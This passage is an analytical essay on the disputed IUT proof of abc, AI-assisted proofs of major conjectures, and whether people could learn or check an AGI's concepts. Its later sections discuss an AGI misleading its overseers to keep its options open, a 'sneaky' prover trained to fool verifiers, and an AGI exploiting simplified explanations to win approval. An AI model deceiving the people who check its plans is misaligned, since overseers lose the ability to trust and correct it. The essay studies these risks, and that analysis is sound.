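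These hypotheses are gaps in the explanation, not the proof, because the Lean code proves the theorem without assuming anything. Mochizuki has published no such proof of the intermediate statement in his skeleton for Corollary 3.12. Rubinstein's guide also works through the simplest case in full, a figure-eight curve called the lemniscate, while readers of IUT never had such a case.

The concepts are also more familiar than those of IUT. According to Torres's summary of his comments to Quanta Magazine, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Specialists use theta lifts and know many of the other ingredients, though few know them all. The main obstacles so far have been the proof's length and the number of subjects it combines. People can divide that kind of work among themselves, as the group theorists did.

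### Masullo's manuscript

On the day Alpöge released his archive, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil hurriedly posted a 940-page proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that Brian Conrad had been studying the manuscript closely for months and had given extensive feedback, and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to enough experts before announcing it.

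Some mathematicians much preferred this manuscript to 17 million lines of code. The mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote "I know what I'll be reading" on the social network Mastodon, after contrasting a serious proof attempt that had held up under months of review with something "inscrutable" from a company.

About eight hours after the announcement, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the manuscript. Masullo himself said it was far from ready. The text that people could read was therefore the one with the mistakes, even though Conrad, one of the most careful readers in the field, had spent months on it. He was still sending corrections and had not certified anything. But because the text was readable, Masullo's critics could say where the problems were, and he could try to repair them.

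### The abc announcement of 7 December

On 7 December Alpöge announced proofs of abc and many other famous conjectures, which he and a colleague had found by working "heavily heavily" with Claude. He wrote that the key was to find "the right definition, at which point everything was ready". The engineer Markus Buehler, quoted in Raw Story, thought that if people verified the results, AI would have moved from solving problems to inventing concepts that solve whole families of them.

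The Chinese press report *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界* (鹭羽, 2026) lists eight results. The most general is Vojta's conjecture, which limits how closely solutions of equations can approach certain places and has abc as a special case. The version of abc has an explicit constant, and there are further versions for number fields.

Other results make older theorems *effective* by adding a limit that can be calculated. Roth's theorem, for example, concerns fractions that come unusually close to a number such as ∛2. The fraction 63/50 differs from ∛2 by about 0.00008, which is less than 1/50^2.4. Roth proved that for any exponent above 2, only finitely many fractions come this close, but his proof gives no way to calculate how large their denominators could be. With an effective version, we could calculate a limit on the denominators and stop searching there.

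Another item is a candidate definition of absolute *shtukas*. Vladimir Drinfeld introduced shtukas for number systems built from polynomials, and mathematicians have long wanted a counterpart for the whole numbers. Alpöge wrote that he was certain Scholze and his collaborators had found it first. The definition may have made the other results possible, and if so, the decisive concept would not have come from AI alone.

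By 8 December Alpöge had released only formal statements. Hunt (2026), in *Levent Alpöge*, counted 41 Lean files with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proofs. The mathematician Daniel Litt said there were no proofs yet but he expected them shortly, and Alpöge said the work would be out soon. The writer Aakash Gupta compared the release to Robert Hooke's 1676 publication of his law of springs as an anagram, which established Hooke's priority without revealing the law. The comparison is only partly right, because Alpöge has withheld his proofs but anyone who knows Lean can read his statements.

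Readers can therefore already look for counterexamples. In one statement, c is at most a particular constant times rad(abc)^1.1. Reyssat's triple has c = 6,436,343 and a radical of 15,042, and 15,042^1.1 is about 39,400, so any constant below 163 would be too small. Such a test could expose a bad mistake in a statement, as Dimitrov's did in 2012, but passing it would be only weak evidence that the statement is true.

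### What a proof of abc would mean for IUT

A proof checked as thoroughly as that of the Riemann hypothesis would settle whether the abc conjecture is true. It would not show that Mochizuki had proved it, and the gap that Project LANA described in July would remain. By 8 December the press had apparently reported no response from Mochizuki or Scholze.

The new results could not refute IUT's conclusions either. Both theories set upper limits on c, and two upper limits cannot contradict each other. Suppose Alpöge's theorem gave c ≤ 1,000·rad(abc)^1.1 and somebody else claimed c ≤ 10⁵⁰·rad(abc)^1.1. The first implies the second, so the second would be true even if the argument for it was bad. If IUT's limits were stronger in some cases, those cases would remain open. Only a result in the opposite direction, such as Masser's theorem that infinitely many curves exceed a certain bound, could show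 that IUT's limits are too low.

A proof of abc could even make one formal test of IUT less useful. In logic, "A implies B" is true whenever B is true, even if A is unrelated to B. If the inequality in Corollary 3.12 could be deduced from an explicit form of abc, somebody could write a valid Lean proof that Theorem 3.11 implies Corollary 3.12 without using any of Mochizuki's reasoning. Lean would accept that proof, but it would not show whether the argument in his papers is valid. Testing his argument would require formalizing its particular steps, including the compatibility condition that LANA identified. A critic could also still look for an abstract counterexample to the step from the theorem to the corollary, since the counterexample need not come from an actual elliptic curve.

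Joshi's claim to have completed Mochizuki's proof would be just as unresolved, and fewer people would have a reason to look into it. Specialists spent hundreds of hours on IUT largely because it promised a proof of abc. With abc settled, people would study the theory only if it interested them for its own sake. Some may still do so, because *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* points to a good deal of material on IUT's ideas that does not depend on the disputed proof. Most of the interest comes from anabelian geometers, who already know much of the background.

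## What these cases suggest about concepts an AGI might develop

Whatever becomes of IUT, its concepts came from a human brain, and most people with similar brains and training could not take them up. Even if an AGI learned in roughly the way people do, people might not recognize its concepts or be able to learn them. The mathematical cases give some reason to think so, though a weaker one than the story of IUT first suggests.

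### An unlabelled model of the world

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers an AGI that learns by principles similar to the brain's. He thinks the human cortex learns largely from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives such as hunger. Programmers would write the AGI's drives, but the AGI would build its own *world-model*, a vast store of patterns and the links between them. The entries would have no labels, and a programmer who opened the file would see only numbers. One entry might correspond to bears and another to something people have no word for.

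Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what the internal parts of such systems do. Byrnes supports their work but gives four reasons not to rely on it. Some entries may be impossible to explain, like the thousands of habits that a charismatic salesperson uses but could hardly describe. Even if careful study could explain any one entry, there would be millions of them. At an hour each, a million entries would keep 500 people busy for a year. The AGI would also keep learning, so the explanations would go out of date. And a company that kept pausing its AGI to study it might lose to a less careful competitor.

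Only the salesperson example concerns concepts that people may be unable to grasp. The other three problems would arise even if every entry were an ordinary human concept. The salesperson's habits are also tacit knowledge, and apprentices do pick up such habits by watching, even though nobody can write them down.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, is more hopeful. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the structure of the world tends to lead different minds in the same surroundings to certain shared concepts. A box of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, but anyone who wants to predict its effect on the rest of the room, for whatever purpose, needs little more than its temperature and pressure.

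Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this idea. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a *latent*, a variable that neither of them observes directly. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for someone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
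- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural for two distant parts of the gas. Either part is enough to work out the temperature, and someone who knows it learns nothing about the movements of the molecules in one part by observing those in the other.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, because otherwise X₁ would still help predict X₂ once Bob's latent is known. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so its value is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it.

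No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from it about X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

Suppose two witnesses each report the result of a hidden coin toss and are independently right 90 percent of the time. Alice's latent is the coin, which satisfies mediation. But if Bob's latent is the first witness's report, he cannot recover the coin from it with certainty. These two reports have no exact natural latent. If each witness instead made 1,000 independent reports, either witness's reports would be enough to determine the result almost with certainty, and the coin would be very nearly natural. Wentworth and Lorell show that their theorems also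 hold approximately in such cases.

Some evidence also suggests that concepts converge. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among all conceivable meanings. Neural networks contain structures that researchers can match to human concepts, and engineers can often combine parts of different networks. The networks are weaker evidence than the babies because most networks learn from text and pictures that people made.

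The theorem has limited implications for an AGI. It assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but people would value an AGI most where it predicts better than they can. It also shows only that a translation exists. The number 30,031 determines its prime factors, 59 and 509, but someone given the number still has to find them, and for large numbers the search can be enormous. Similarly, Bob's concepts could determine Alice's even if Bob could never work hers out.

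Wentworth introduced an earlier stage of the project in the post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and readers raised objections from human history. One noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and suggested that people might be a "pre-0 culture" compared with an AGI. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island during a voyage between two others and track its position against the stars. The third island is sometimes imaginary, so it cannot be an emergency refuge, as some anthropologists thought. The navigators had just as much trouble understanding Western maps.

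Wentworth answered a similar objection by saying that people on a tropical island may never use the concept of snow, but that natural concepts are distinct enough that any two minds that do use it will mean the same thing by it. If he is right, an AGI and its users are unlikely to mean subtly different things by "snow". His answer doesn't cover concepts that only the AGI has, and it may not extend to values. Another reader thought "trees" was a much better candidate for a natural concept than "justice", which probably depends on human instincts and their evolutionary history.

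Zero and snow are easy to learn once somebody explains them, but in the mathematical cases, people tried hard to explain their concepts and still had difficulty.

### The argument from mathematics

One can set out the argument from IUT to AGI as follows:

1. A human brain produced the concepts of IUT.
2. Other specialists, with the same kind of brain and years of relevant training, tried to take up these concepts and could not.
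3. Learning as humans do therefore does not guarantee that others can share one's concepts.
4. A brain-like AGI would differ from people at least as much as people differ from one another.
5. People therefore cannot count on sharing an AGI's concepts just because it learns as they do.

The reasoning is valid as far as it goes, because a single counterexample is enough to defeat a guarantee. The fourth step is plausible, since an AGI could have different drives, far more memory and no human childhood. The second step is the weak one, because Hoshi and Yamashita learned the theory, and the members of Project LANA understood it well enough to reduce their difficulty to one condition. The project's members had taken up many of Mochizuki's concepts but could not share his certainty that Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

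The main objection is that IUT may have failed to spread because its key step is invalid. If so, the readers who got stuck there had read the proof correctly rather than missed a deep idea, and the case would show only that specialists do not accept a proof with a gap.

The argument then has to rely on concepts that nobody thinks are mistaken. Thurston's theorems about foliations were sound, but within a few years hardly anyone was entering the field. Condensed mathematics passed a computer check and is still hard to learn. An AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but at first nobody could explain all of it. However, Thurston later taught a community to think about three-dimensional spaces as he did, and specialists are already working through the Riemann proof.

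These cases suggest that sharing a concept can take years even between people with similar brains and training, and may never happen unless somebody works hard to explain it. They do not show that some correct concepts are impossible for people to learn. IUT would be the closest example if its disputed step turned out to be valid, because Hoshi spent more than a year explaining that step to capable and willing colleagues.

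A deep theory looks much like a mistaken one to someone who cannot follow it. Both may have strange definitions and a few confident insiders who tell the many lost readers to study more. If both kinds of theory lose their readers about equally often, confusion among readers is not evidence for either. Outsiders need something they can check for themselves, such as the never-decreasing quantity in the first few pages of Perelman's work. People who could not follow an AGI's reasons for a plan would have the same difficulty telling an insight from an error, and they might have to decide within days.

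### Where the comparison breaks down

A proof assistant can confirm a theorem that nobody understands, but most plans and beliefs about the world cannot be checked this way. Suppose an AGI recommends a new way of running a dam. It could prove that the method prevents floods in a mathematical model of the river, but somebody would still have to judge whether the model matches the river. Definitions are also harder to settle outside mathematics. Nobody has a definition of harm or consent as exact as the one specialists share for the Monster group.

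Observed results can partly replace a checker. People can judge weather forecasts by whether they come true and a chess program by whether it wins. This works for predictions that people can test often and easily, but not for a plan they can try only once.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two neural networks can do equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and can then behave differently on new cases. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39. A system that had learned to call all numbers of this form prime would match a genuine test for primes in those forty cases, then fail at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41². The paper concludes that standard testing cannot provide enough assurance that a widely used, generally intelligent system is safe.

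In other respects, an AGI would be easier to learn from than Mochizuki was. It could answer questions at any hour and write a separate introduction for every reader. Researchers could also record its internal activity, alter parts of it and run the same copy again, which nobody can do with a mathematician. But the main obstacle with IUT was the hundreds of hours readers needed to learn it, and an AGI could reduce that time only by teaching better.

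An AGI might also have reasons to mislead, whereas mathematicians could treat the dispute over IUT as a question of honest error. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable AGI with preferences about the distant future will probably try to keep its options open, and people who understood its plans might remove some of those options. Such a system could use its patience and its knowledge of each listener to make a bad explanation convincing, so a listener's feeling of understanding would be weak evidence that the explanation is true.

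### Experiments with chess and school mathematics

Researchers have already tried to teach people concepts from a machine. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess by playing against itself without studying human games, so it could not have copied its concepts from people. This makes it a better test than a system that learns from human writing. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that strong human players lacked.

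AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues scored positions by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. They searched for sets of weights that gave higher scores to positions on lines of play AlphaZero preferred than to positions on lines it rejected. For example, if the lists had only two numbers, with (3, 1) for a preferred position and (1, 2) for a rejected one, the weights (1, 0) would give scores of 3 and 1. Each set of weights that worked was a candidate concept.

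They then kept only the candidate concepts that another AI agent could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games. For each remaining concept, they collected positions in which it mattered and turned them into puzzles.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally tried a new set. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, though the teaching failed for one concept. If the three stages had equal numbers of puzzles, each test had only 12 to 16, so the largest gain amounts to about five more correct answers and the smallest to about one.

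An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have become better at guessing its choices without learning the intended concept. Practice on any difficult puzzles might also have improved their scores. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the human study as preliminary and the result as a proof of concept.

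Before testing the grandmasters, Schut and colleagues removed every concept that another machine could not learn from examples. The experiment therefore suggests that human experts can learn some machine concepts, but it cannot show how many. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and most chess players might have gained nothing from the same puzzles.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could detect human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, in the successive layers of calculation of a network that plays at grandmaster level and has 270 million parameters. Their accuracy was up to 85 percent in the early layers, but fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play. Guessing would be right 50 percent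 of the time on a yes-or-no question with equally common answers.

Lomasov and colleagues say the deeper layers drift toward "alien representations", but failing to find a familiar concept does not show that an unfamiliar one has replaced it. The deeper layers might hold the same information in a form the tests could not detect, or they might mostly turn a judgement about the position into a choice of move. If they do contain new concepts, methods like those of Schut and colleagues could help researchers look for them.

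An earlier OpenAI experiment studied explanations rather than concepts. Training a language model only to get the right answers can make its solutions harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a model on school mathematics problems in a game with a smaller model, the *verifier*, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned them for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Over many rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

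People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. A small model can help train a larger one to write solutions that people find easier to check. But the same game produced a prover that was better at deceiving people, and an AGI's users would not know in advance which kind of prover they had. The people checking the solutions already understood every concept in school mathematics, so the experiment shows how to improve an explanation for readers who have the necessary concepts, which is not what IUT's readers needed.

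### Which of the mathematicians' responses would work for an AGI

Outside mathematics, certifying work without understanding it is most practical when people can specify exactly what the work must do. An AGI could design a computer chip or write a program and supply a formal proof that the chip or program meets its specification. People would have to read the specification, as they read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but not the proof. A specification for a medical treatment or an economic policy would leave out too much for this to work.

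An AGI's users could also insist on a less ambitious plan that they can follow, much as Conrad wanted a weaker inequality from the speakers at Oxford. This would often be sensible, though they would give up some of the benefit. Asking for a simpler *explanation* of the original plan is riskier, because the explanation may leave out the real reason for the plan. Scholze and Stix simplified IUT, and Mochizuki still says that they removed the part that mattered. An AGI that wanted its plan approved would have no reason to raise a similar objection to a simplification that made the plan look better.

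Independent rederivation helped to settle the dispute between the two groups of topologists. Here it would mean giving the same problem to a separately built AI system without showing it the first answer. But if both systems learned from similar data by similar methods, they might make the same mistake. Agreement between them would also support only the conclusion, just as another proof of abc would not show that Mochizuki's argument works. That may be enough for people who only want to know whether a dam is safe, but people deciding whether to trust the AGI's next recommendation need to know whether its reasoning was sound.

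Project LANA is a better model for neutral review than the journal that accepted Mochizuki's papers. Its members included an insider and capable outsiders, and they were free to report that they were stuck. Companies could arrange something similar for an AGI, as long as the reviewers did not depend on the developer for their jobs. But LANA had Hoshi to explain the theory. If no one except the AGI understood its concepts, the reviewers would have to learn them from the system they were judging.

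O'Neil's rule that the inventor must convince everyone else makes even more sense for an AGI than for a mathematician, since explaining would take the machine little effort. The rule works in mathematics partly because waiting does little harm, and nobody was hurt while abc stayed open for years. But a company that refuses to act on an AGI's advice until its staff understand it may lose to a rival that acts at once, which is Byrnes's worry about pausing to study a system. The rule would therefore have to bind competitors as well. It should also require evidence that people can check, because an AGI would be rewarded for being persuasive if it only had to convince them.
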